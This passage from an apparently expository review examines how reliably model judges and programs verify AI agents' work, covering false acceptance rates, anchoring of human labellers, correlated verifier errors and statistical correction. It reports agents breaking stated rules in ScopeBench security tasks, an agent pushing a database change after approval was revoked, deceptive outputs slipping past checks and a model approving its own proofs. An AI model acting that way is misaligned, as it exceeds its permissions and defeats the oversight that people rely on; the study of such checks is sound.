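The researchers tested the verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model, and released both sets as CUAVerifierBench. In-house annotators labelled the 140 runs in the first set. Contractors managed by the company Browserbase labelled the 106 runs in the second, with two people judging each run and a third breaking ties. The table compares the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts with those of two older judges, WebJudge and the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark.

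| Judge | Model | False acceptance, first / second set | False rejection, first / second set | Kappa, first / second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
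| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |

Giving the older judges a stronger model made them much stricter. They accepted fewer failed runs but also rejected more successful ones, and WebJudge's kappa on the first set fell. This is probably because the stronger model detects more apparent problems while still working from incomplete evidence. WebJudge passes along at most five screenshots from the whole run, so proof that the agent met some requirement may be missing. The WebVoyager judge doesn't see the full list of the agent's actions. Given such gaps, a careful judge may reject a successful run that a careless one would accept.

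A strict verifier also needs to distinguish minor flaws from critical ones. During development, the Universal Verifier marked many runs as failures over trivial points until its designer added rules to make this distinction. The pattern also appears outside Microsoft's tests. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave an older checklist judge a stronger Gemini model, and the average of its sensitivity and specificity on a set of hard runs fell from 62.5% to 58.4%.

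Microsoft's results suggest that the Universal Verifier's advantage depends on both its design and its model, although the researchers attribute it to the design alone. With GPT-4o, the verifier accepted 36% of failed runs in the first set and rejected 12% of successful ones, compared with 45% and 24% for the WebVoyager judge using the same model. The verifier's false acceptance rate came close to zero only with GPT-5.2.

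The 1% false acceptance rate is weak evidence. The published rates imply that the first set contains only about 59 failed runs, and one false acceptance among 59 is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%. The designer also spent three weeks and 32 experiments improving the verifier's agreement with the labels on these same 140 runs. The second set is a better guide to how the verifier would perform on new work, and the false acceptance rate there was 8%. But only about 17 runs in that set count as successes, so its 31% false rejection rate is based on just five or six runs.

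Even so, the verifier clearly rejects a lot of good work, which lowers the success rates it produces. On the WebVoyager tasks, Fara-7B succeeded 74.6% of the time according to the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The first figure is probably much too high and the second somewhat too low.

### How good the human labels are

The researchers say that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. On the second set, the verifier's kappa with the human labels was 0.58, and the two annotators' kappa with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57. But the 0.58 is based on labels from after the annotators had seen the verifier's verdict. They first judged each run without it, then saw the verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

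| Second set, outcome | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that people accepted (inferred from the rates) | about 29 | about 17 |
| Verifier's kappa with people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Verifier's false rejection rate | 62% | 35% |
| Verifier's false acceptance rate | 5% | 4% |
| Annotators' kappa with each other | 0.57 | 0.53 |

(The 0.58 and 31% given earlier are averages over three passes of the verifier, which is probably why they differ from the last column.)

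With independent labels, the verifier agreed with the annotators noticeably less than they agreed with each other, and it rejected most of the runs they had accepted. The comparison slightly favors the verifier, because its verdicts are compared with a majority label, which should be less noisy than one annotator's opinion, while each annotator is compared with one other annotator at a time.

Annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments after seeing the verifier's reasons. One explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency for a judgment to move towards a value the person has just seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who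 saw 65 guessed 45%. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a model can also anchor crowdworkers labelling a deliberately ambiguous task, but leaves open whether specialists would be as easily swayed.

One annotator gave convincing examples of real failures that people had missed. One agent, asked to list some neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn, found the names but never gave them to the user. Another, asked to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions, set the filters correctly but chose a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the results. The annotator had given both runs too much credit because the work looked methodical. Anyone can confirm these mistakes from the trace.

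The second round of labels isn't necessarily a fair test of the verifier. Even if every changed label was a correction, annotators were correcting only the mistakes that the verifier had pointed out, and nobody alerted them to failures that both they and the verifier had missed. Agreement with the verifier would therefore rise by more than the labels improved. The direction of the changes also doesn't show that people are too lenient. Of the 34 changed judgments, 31 went from success to failure, but most of the opportunities to change lay in that direction, because by the first-round labels the verifier had rejected about 18 runs that people accepted and accepted only about four that they rejected.

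The true values probably fall between the two columns, because people overlooked some failures in the first round and the second-round labels are not independent of the verifier. New annotators could settle the disputed runs if they saw the arguments for both verdicts without knowing which came from the verifier. The older judges' scores on the second set also depend on the second-round labels, but this can't explain the whole gap. The WebVoyager judge accepted about 53 of the 89 runs finally labelled as failures. Excluding the dozen or so that people had originally accepted, it still accepted more than half of the rest.

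Expert labels made without a verifier's help also have problems. In AgentRewardBench, a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of the runs checked, but Lù and colleagues checked only GPT-4o's runs on WebArena. The Microsoft researchers reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench runs labelled successful and considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. If eight in 30 is typical, a judge that reproduced these labels perfectly would accept many failed runs.

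This re-check was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. It also relied on one expert applying Microsoft's guidelines, and it looked only at runs labelled successful, so it could not find successes mislabelled as failures. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, took more care to keep human judgments independent when they re-examined 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. Two groups of people labelled 104 of the runs without seeing each other's labels or the model judges' verdicts. For the other 46 runs, the final labels used the verdict the model judges shared. By these final labels, the agent had completed the task in 10.7% of the 150 runs.

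### Judges that gather their own evidence

The Universal Verifier can examine only what the trace recorded. Several judges published in late 2026 gather evidence themselves by searching the trace, opening files, querying databases or running the agent's code.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a judge called Sauron that must support each verdict with facts it has checked. Suppose a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a report. One model, the investigator, finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the agent retrieved. It gives the exact source location for each claim. A separate component fetches the source and checks the claim, using code for exact values and a second model for anything that needs interpretation. The second model sees only the claim and the cited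 passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it. Sauron can mark a criterion as met or unmet only if checked claims support that verdict. If a criterion is still undecided when the budget runs out, it counts as unmet.

Sauron judged 2,586 criteria from 100 runs by a personal assistant. People labelled about 30% of them unmet. Sauron wrongly accepted 21 criteria and wrongly rejected 44. With the same model, Gandalf, the judge introduced in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, wrongly accepted 43 and wrongly rejected 78. Sauron cost about $3 per run, 23% less than Gandalf, because it retrieves only the parts of the record it needs.

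Simply giving a judge the full trace did not work as well. The researchers planted faults in 637 recorded runs, such as removing a tool call or changing a stored value after the agent had reported it, and paired each with a version without the fault. Sauron gave the correct verdict on 97% of the faulty versions and the wrong one on 2% of the others. Gandalf with the full trace was correct on 74% of the faulty versions and wrong on 7% of the others. The researchers acknowledge that, as with program checks, a high score on planted faults doesn't show how well a judge would work against an agent that had learned to mislead it.

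Human agreement was much higher here than in Microsoft's second set. Two annotators agreed on 95% of the criteria before a senior colleague settled their differences. If each marked about 30% as unmet, their kappa was roughly 0.88. People seem to agree more readily on whether a report contains a particular figure than on whether a whole run succeeded, which is a good reason to ask narrow questions. But Sauron's labels differed from the final ones 65 times, an average of once every 1.5 runs, so passing a run only if it meets every criterion could still produce many wrong verdicts.

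VeriCUA, the judge that Sun and colleagues built, inspects the agent's computer and may decline to give a verdict. It begins this inspection before writing its rubric, which the Universal Verifier avoids doing. The judge can't tell from a request to save a note where the app keeps its notes, so a rubric written without inspecting the computer may assume the wrong place. To keep the rubric from being fitted to what the agent did, every compulsory criterion must follow from the user's request, and the judge uses what it learns from the computer only to interpret the criteria and find evidence.

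On phone tasks, VeriCUA accepted 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary model judge and 16.9% for programs written by a model. On scientific software, the rates were 5.4% for VeriCUA, 24.8% for the judge and 21.7% for the programs. VeriCUA gave no verdict on 18% of the phone runs and 30% of the scientific ones, and these count as rejections. Under that rule, it accepted only 60% of successful scientific runs, the same share as the ordinary judge and less than the programs' 72.5%. The reference labels came from the benchmarks' official program checks, so these tests do not show how well VeriCUA agrees with people.

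*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge of this kind can choose the best of several attempts. One model lists what the task requires without seeing the agent's work. Other models propose tests, run them and review the results, and ordinary code then works out the verdict. On 36 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, some of an agent's five recorded attempts had passed and others had failed. The new judge ranked a passing attempt first on 30 of these tasks, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model to score the written traces. Most of the second judge's scores were so close that tiny differences decided the ranking. But the new judge's ranking counted as correct if any of the attempts tied for first place had passed, and its coarse verdicts make ties more likely, so its real advantage may be smaller.

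The researchers also had the judge send objections and counterexamples to an agent as it worked. The number of tasks solved rose from 63 to 73 out of 87 on Terminal-Bench, from 37 to 45 out of 50 on a set of security tasks, and from 8 to 11 out of 12 on hard mathematics problems. These results come from one run per task, and the runs with the judge took about ten times as long. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the quality of the objections.

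The same judge caught an error that the benchmark's own tests had missed. The task was to write a fast program for finding a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector. One agent's program passed the official tests, which checked correctness on only one random matrix of each size. The judge tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's answer broke the condition stated in the task. The model judge came up with the test, and running the code showed that the program was wrong.

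Better evidence does little to prevent errors in how a verifier reads a criterion. Of Sauron's 65 disagreements with the human labels, 62 were about how to read the criterion rather than what the agent had done. In 48 of them, Sauron read it more strictly than the annotators did. For example, one criterion required a report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The report said "next billing May 22", which the annotators accepted and Sauron rejected. Similarly, in two of its six mistakes on Terminal-Bench, Agent-as-a-Verifier rejected the only passing attempt because it took one clause of the task too literally.

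## The case for several verifiers, and how often they share errors

Programs and model judges often make different mistakes. In AgentProofBench, programs caught more of the errors planted in collections of records, while the model judge was more accurate on ordinary runs. People who favour several verifiers argue that developers will never remove every weakness from one verifier, but a bad output can pass two only where both are weak. If the verifiers' errors are unrelated, a few mediocre ones can together be as reliable as an excellent one, and they are easier to build. The mathematics is correct, but whether it applies in practice depends on how often verifiers make the same mistakes.

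### How independent checks multiply the odds

The argument is clearest in terms of *odds*, the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. As before, let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $s$ the verifier's sensitivity and $f$ its false acceptance rate. Of all outputs, a share $sc$ are correct and accepted, and a share $f(1-c)$ are wrong and accepted. The odds that an accepted output is correct are therefore

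$$\frac{sc}{f(1-c)} = \frac{s}{f}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

This is Bayes' rule written with odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by $s/f$, however good the agent is. The verifier in the first example accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, so its factor is nine.

Now add a second verifier with the same error rates, and assume that its errors are independent of the first one's. This means that it accepts 10% of the wrong outputs that the first verifier accepted, just as it accepts 10% of those that the first rejected, and likewise 90% of the correct outputs in either group. Its acceptance then multiplies the odds by nine again, and if $k$ such verifiers must all accept, the odds grow by a factor of $(s/f)^k$. For the weaker agent from earlier, which gets 100 of 1,000 outputs right, the effect is dramatic:

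| Checks passed | Correct outputs left | Wrong outputs left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 72.9 | 0.9 | 98.8% |

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves the general rule and shows that the number of verifiers needed grows only with the logarithm of the target odds. Five would be enough for more than 99.9% of this agent's accepted work to be correct. A verifier that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often has a factor of one, so it adds nothing. Three checks also reject 27 of the 100 correct outputs, though an agent that may retry until an output is accepted can recover some of that loss.

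### A proof search with three verifiers

A mathematical example from October 2026 shows why developers want a second opinion. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) had agents work on an open problem about error-correcting codes, which is to find the largest share of erasures a code can survive when two people exchange bits and an adversary erases some of them. The agents wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which no program could check. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) therefore read every attempt that an agent presented as complete, and all three had to approve it.

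Twelve attempts got that far. Gemini approved three of them, calling one "mathematically rigorous, complete", but GPT rejected all three. If Gemini had been the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution to an open problem three times.

This is weaker evidence for using several verifiers than it first appears. In 10 of the 12 events, Claude returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the system counted as a rejection, so those attempts would have failed whatever GPT decided. No expert examined the three disputed proofs, although the researchers still regard the problem as open. Gemini had also written 10 of the 12 attempts, so at least one of its three approvals was for its own work. A second call to Gemini, or a rule against models grading themselves, might have stopped some of the approvals, but Xu and colleagues did not test either. GPT alone would have rejected all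 three proofs, but using both models meant that nobody had to know in advance which one to trust.

### Measuring disagreement

The simplest way to compare several verifiers is a matrix showing how often each pair gives different verdicts on the same outputs. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) includes one for four programs that check mathematical answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection of a rewritten answer is an error and nobody has to label the answers.

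| | LaTeX setting | String comparison | Three-step checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-expression setting | 49.9% | 48.0% | 53.4% |
| LaTeX setting | | 31.4% | 22.0% |
| String comparison | | | 0.4% |

The first two checkers are settings of the same software library. One reads LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas, and the other reads plain expressions. They disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs, so a model's mathematics score could depend heavily on a setting that papers rarely report. Some of the disagreement is expected, because about 27% of the pairs use forms that the plain-expression setting is not meant to handle.

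The matrix also counts errors that two checkers share as agreement. For example, both settings rejected the fraction ½ when a full stop followed it. The published rejection rates imply that both settings wrongly rejected about 14% of the pairs.

Low disagreement can also be misleading when verifiers are compared only on correct answers. The string comparison and the three-step checker disagreed on only 0.4% of the equivalent pairs that both could judge. Xin also tested them on wrong answers that were off by one. The three-step checker allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 in place of 10,000, along with every other off-by-one answer it judged where the reference was 10,000 or more. The string comparison rejected them all.

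When verifiers disagree, the final result depends on the rule for combining them. If three independent verifiers like the one in the odds example must all accept an output, 0.1% of wrong outputs and 72.9% of correct ones pass. Under a majority rule, 2.8% of wrong outputs and 97.2% of correct ones pass. If one approval is enough, the figures are 27.1% and 99.9%.

*TheoremForge* (Tao and Xu, 2026) shows how much the rule for combining judges' verdicts can change a measured success rate. The system translates mathematical problems into the formal language Lean and tries to prove them. Lean checks the proof but can't check whether the translated statement still means the same as the original, so a panel of model judges decides that. When the system used Gemini-3-Pro, 16% of 100 problems counted as solved if every judge had to approve, 33% under the majority rule (which accepts ties) and 36% if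 one approval was enough. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 54% for GPT and Qwen-Max to 90% for two Gemini models.

Tao and Xu describe the strictest and most lenient figures as bounds on the reported success rate. These figures do not bound the true rate, because every judge might approve the same mistranslation. If that happened often enough, the true rate would be below 16%, and comparing the judges would not reveal it.

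Finding shared errors takes reference labels. With labels, evaluators can mark each verdict as right or wrong and calculate the correlation between two verifiers' mistakes, usually written $\phi$. Cohen's kappa, by contrast, is usually calculated from the verdicts themselves. Suppose two verifiers each accept 40 of 400 wrong outputs. If their errors are independent, they should both accept about four. If they both accept 22, the correlation among wrong outputs is

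$$\phi = \frac{0.055 - 0.10^2}{0.10 \times 0.90} = 0.5,$$

and five and a half times as many errors pass both checks as the odds rule predicts.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

The *effective number of votes* expresses this correlation as a number of independent voters. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, so interviewing ten of them is less informative than interviewing ten people from different places. If $k$ verifiers have an average error correlation of $\phi$, the effective number is

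$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}.$$

It equals $k$ when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. However many verifiers someone adds, it can't exceed $1/\phi$.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise this to at most about 2.6.

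All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli estimates that the error rate would be about 0.02% if each judge kept its accuracy but erred independently. The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of all items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Finding the best judge requires labels, which a team that relies on a panel may not have.

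Using models from different companies helped little. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

These are short language questions, not agent runs, and some are ambiguous, so an "error" may only mean siding with a large minority of the 100 people. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. It had 1.99 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, where each item has a fixed answer.

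It would be convenient to estimate each judge's accuracy from the verdicts alone and then discount the weak ones. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for this in 1979. It is called *latent-class estimation* because it treats the right answer as a hidden category:

1. Guess the right answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates as if the guesses were correct.
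3. Use those rates to revise the guesses, giving more weight to the judges that now look reliable.
4. Repeat until the estimates stop changing.

The method requires the judges' errors to be independent because it uses agreement between judges as evidence of the truth. If two of three judges are copies of the same model, they always agree and always form the majority, so the method rates them as perfect and counts every objection from the third judge as a mistake. On Kohli's main dataset, the method was right 70.7% of the time, less often than a simple majority vote, but on another dataset it beat the majority vote by 0.8 points. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy improved the main result by only 0.2 points.

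### Do judges of agents' work share errors?

Evidence from agents' work is more encouraging for the use of several verifiers. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people label 2,458 criteria for research reports and coding runs, then tested model judges on them. The errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16.1% on the research reports and 20.6% on the coding runs. These judges are also much more accurate than Kohli's panel, so a second one can correct many of the first one's mistakes.

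The overlap is still larger than chance would produce. If two judges each erred independently on 8% of the criteria, a typical rate for the better judges on research reports, only 8% of one judge's errors would also be errors of the other. The odds rule would therefore overstate the benefit of a second judge here too, though by less than on Kohli's questions. Judges of whole runs may well share more errors, because Peng and colleagues asked narrow questions, such as whether a report meets one requirement, and removed ambiguous criteria beforehand.

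Verifiers may share errors because some failures look more convincing than others to all of them. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested this on the expert-labelled web runs in AgentRewardBench. Model judges accepted 12.4% of failed runs on average when no other agent had solved the task, and 23% to 26% when at least one had. All 15 evaluators showed this tendency.

This is clear evidence of a common pattern, but the pattern is too weak to explain correlations like Kohli's. If the failed runs were split evenly between the two groups, the difference in acceptance rates would give two otherwise independent judges a correlation of less than 0.03. Any larger correlation must come from something more specific, such as a kind of mistake that most models overlook or a misleading screenshot that they all rely on.

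### Why later checks catch fewer errors

Correlation between checks matters more as the number of checks grows. In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong outputs, half are obviously wrong and half are deceptive. Each check accepts 10% of the obvious errors and 50% of the deceptive ones, or 30% on average. The first check accepts about 5 obvious errors and 25 deceptive ones. The second check therefore receives mostly deceptive errors and accepts 13 of the 30, or 43%. The third accepts 48% of what remains. The checks are equally accurate, but later ones accept a larger share of the errors they receive because earlier ones have already removed most of the obvious errors.

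*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, July 2026) turned this into a general theory. Let $a$ be the probability that a check accepts a particular wrong output. The odds rule assumes that $a$ is the same for every wrong output, so a share $f^k$ of them pass $k$ checks. If $a$ varies, the share that passes is the average of $a^k$, which is always larger than $f^k$ for two or more checks. As checks are added, deceptive outputs soon account for most of this average.

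Han's main example starts with equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs. Each check accepts all the correct outputs and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. Two checks' verdicts on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3.

| Checks passed | Share correct if errors are independent | Share correct with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
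| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The two columns are equal after one check, so a single check does not reveal the problem. After five checks, a developer who assumed that the checks' errors were independent would expect about 0.2% of accepted outputs to be wrong, but the true figure is 4.7%.

In this example the share of correct outputs keeps rising, although slowly. It stops rising if there are some errors that the verifiers never catch. Let $b$ be the share of wrong outputs that pass every check. Even with unlimited checks, the share of accepted outputs that are correct cannot exceed

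$$\frac{c}{c + b(1-c)}.$$

Suppose that the checks never catch 5% of errors. The stronger agent in the first example gets 600 of 1,000 outputs right, so 20 of its 400 errors always remain, and at most 96.8% of its accepted outputs can be correct. The weaker agent gets only 100 right, so 45 of its 900 errors remain, and the ceiling is 69.0%. Adding more checks of the same kind would cost money without raising either ceiling.

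More checks can make the accepted work worse. In another of Han's examples, verifiers accept, on average, 67% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted outputs that are correct rises to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after twenty. Some deceptive errors pass almost every time, but hardly any correct outputs do, so a long series of checks eventually removes correct outputs faster than wrong ones.

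All of Han's figures are theoretical or come from simulated data. The theory also treats the checks as interchangeable, which suits repeated calls to one model better than a mixture of programs and judges. Some real evidence supports the assumption that certain tasks are harder to judge. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined one mathematics checker's verdicts on eight answers to the same question and found a correlation of 0.53 between its errors. Because the study covers only one verifier, it shows that errors concentrate on particular questions, but not that different verifiers get the same questions wrong.

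To measure the correlation in their own systems, developers need a set of wrong outputs that their agent actually produced, and two verdicts on each. The ceiling is much harder to measure. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per output were barely enough to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but 50 made the difference clear.

### Different evidence instead of more votes

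When two verifiers disagree about whether an output is correct, at least one of them must be wrong, and finding such cases takes no labels. Disagreement can therefore help people choose which runs to review, and some audits sample more of the runs on which verifiers disagree. Dong and colleagues had models from two companies label the 150 computer-use runs in their study. The models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 runs, and people reviewed all of these.

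Agreement between the two models proves much less, because both can miss the same problem. If they did so in any of the 46 runs that kept their shared label, the error is still in the data. Measuring how often this happens requires human review or better evidence.

People who favour several verifiers have a good reply: combine verifiers that use different evidence. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested this with simulated changes to computer systems. In one scenario, an agent tries to change the structure of a database after someone has revoked approval for the change. The agent and the first verifier both read an old copy of the records, which still shows the approval. The researchers then added a second verifier and let a change go ahead only if both approved. They varied whether the second verifier used the same model as the first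 and whether it used the same data source.

The first verifier alone approved 75.0% of unsafe changes. The last column below shows the values expected from the individual approval rates if the two verifiers' errors were independent.

| Second verifier | Unsafe changes both approved | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% | 57% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% | 48% |
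| Same model, separate source | 33.3% | 28% |
| Different model, separate source | 22.9% | 19% |

Asking the same model again about the same data barely reduced unsafe approvals. Changing the model reduced them by 11.3 percentage points, and changing the data source reduced them by 40.9 points.

Most of that gain came from better information rather than from adding a second verifier. With the separate source, the original model alone approved 37.3% of unsafe changes, only slightly more than the pair did. The second verifier in the safest pair also rejected 62.8% of the safe changes it judged. The verifiers were small models with poor accuracy, and the researchers chose how often each source would be out of date, which partly determined the result. When they repeated the test with questions about financial documents, changing the source did not have the same effect.

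In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) used another kind of evidence, the result of running code, as one vote in a panel. Seven model judges first read 3,241 programs without running them. Their majority verdict was right 82.4% of the time, and they had 2.61 effective votes between them. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge with the result of running a fifth of the official tests. Accuracy rose to 84.3%, although the effective number of votes was almost unchanged at 2.57.

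All the improvement came from the 16% of programs on which the judges had split four to three, since replacing one vote can't change any other result. In one of these cases, the program used a correct formula for the number of *n*-digit integers that start or end with 1. The program passed the tests, but four judges rejected it, one after deriving a wrong formula. The effective number of votes is an average over all cases, so it can fail to reflect a large improvement in a few of them.

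The tests did even better without the panel. They were right 87.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single judge. The tests had an unfair advantage, because the reference labels came from the full version of the same test suite. Still, Zheng and colleagues, Kohli and Shu all found that one good verifier or source could match or nearly match a combination that included weaker ones. A team with a limited budget should probably look for the best available evidence before paying for more verdicts.

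A second kind of check is most useful when the first misses some type of fault entirely. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a program that applied eight rules to agents' traces, such as whether the values the agent used had come from the request or an earlier result. The program caught every planted fault of four types and none of the other two, so running it again would not have helped. A new rule about the required order of steps caught all 50 faults of one missed type, the use of a wrong tool, without flagging any clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by real agents that the original program had passed, so it may reject a lot of good work.

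A verifier that searches the trace for evidence against an agent's beliefs might catch errors that another reading of the final answer would miss. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained a message or observation that contradicted a mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But the study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often the same search would raise false alarms about successful ones.

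## The case for correcting verdicts with human labels

An evaluator can estimate an agent's success rate even if the verifier gets some verdicts wrong. Epidemiologists can similarly estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misdiagnoses some patients, as long as they know its rates of false positives and false negatives. People who favour correction treat verdicts the same way. They use a few hundred careful human labels to estimate the verifier's error rates, then use those rates to turn thousands of cheap verdicts into an estimate of the true success rate with a valid confidence interval. The correction can't identify which runs the verifier got wrong, so it doesn't help with accepting or rejecting individual runs at a gate, or with choosing which outputs to use.

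### Recovering the true rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for disease surveys. With $c$ again the share of outputs that are correct, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false acceptance rate, the verifier's overall acceptance rate is

$$v = s\,c + f(1-c).$$

Solving for $c$, and writing specificity for $1-f$, gives

$$c = \frac{v - f}{s - f} = \frac{\text{acceptance rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

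The verifier in the opening example has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and it accepts 58% of the stronger agent's outputs. The corrected rate is (0.58 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.48/0.80, or 60%. For the weaker agent, an acceptance rate of 18% becomes 0.08/0.80, or 10%. Both match the true rates, and the correction widens the measured gap between the agents from 40 points to 50.

The denominator, $s - f$, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies any error in its inputs. With a J of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

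### How wide the interval should be

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the two error rates from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that takes this into account. If there are $n$ verdicts, and people have labelled $m_1$ correct outputs and $m_0$ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

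$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{v(1-v)}{n} + \frac{c^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-c)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right].$$

The first term shrinks as the verifier judges more outputs, but the other two shrink only as people label more of them. The table applies the formula to the opening example and gives the half-width of a 95% interval, in percentage points.

| What the interval includes | Stronger agent (60%) | Weaker agent (10%) |
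|---|---|---|
| 1,000 verdicts, error rates treated as known | ±3.8 | ±3.0 |
| 1,000 verdicts, error rates from 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs | ±6.5 | ±7.3 |
| Unlimited verdicts, same 200 labels | ±5.3 | ±6.7 |

Ignoring the uncertainty in the error rates would make the weaker agent's interval less than half as wide as it should be. Running the verifier on a million more outputs would barely narrow the correct interval.

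Lee and colleagues tested their corrected interval in a simulation with 1,000 verdicts, 200 labels and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw acceptance rate almost never did. For small samples, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate estimate, so a judge that makes no mistakes on ten outputs isn't treated as perfect.

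Their other suggestion is to divide the labels unevenly. If an agent usually fails, the verifier has many more chances to accept a wrong output than to reject a correct one, so the false acceptance rate matters more. They start with a pilot of about ten correct and ten wrong outputs, then aim for

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \frac{1-v}{v}\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-s}}.$$

For the weaker agent, this means using 164 of the 200 labels on wrong outputs and 36 on correct ones, which narrows the interval from ±7.3 to ±6.1 points. But nobody knows which outputs are correct before labelling them, so finding 36 correct ones from an agent that is right 10% of the time would take about 360 labels. Evaluators can avoid this extra labelling by reusing labels of other agents' outputs, but this is safe only if the verifier's error rates are the same for all the agents.

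### Correcting an agent evaluation and a benchmark audit

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) used the correction to estimate how often agents exceed their permissions. It gave eight models 30 security tasks whose goals an agent could reach only by breaking a stated rule. In one, the agent has to check whether an ordinary helpdesk account can read a secret code in a restricted ticket. The only way to read it is to reassign the ticket, which the rules forbid. Any agent that reports the code has therefore broken the rules, and a program can check for the code. A model judge reads the other runs, because an agent can also break the rules without finding or reporting the code. The program proved violations in 227 of 1,440 runs, and the judge flagged another 331.

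An expert then labelled 100 of the runs that the judge had read, 50 flagged and 50 not, without seeing its verdicts. The expert found 36 violations, all in flagged runs, and considered the other 14 flagged runs clean. Because the judge had flagged only 27% of the runs it read, the researchers reweighted the sample to match, and estimated that the judge wrongly flags 9.5% of clean runs. The judge flagged 22.7% of the Claude Opus 4.8 runs it read, and the correction lowers this to (22.7 − 9.5)/(100 − 9.5) = 14.6%. When the violations that the program proved are also counted, Opus kept to the rules in 77.4% of runs, up from 70.0% before the correction.

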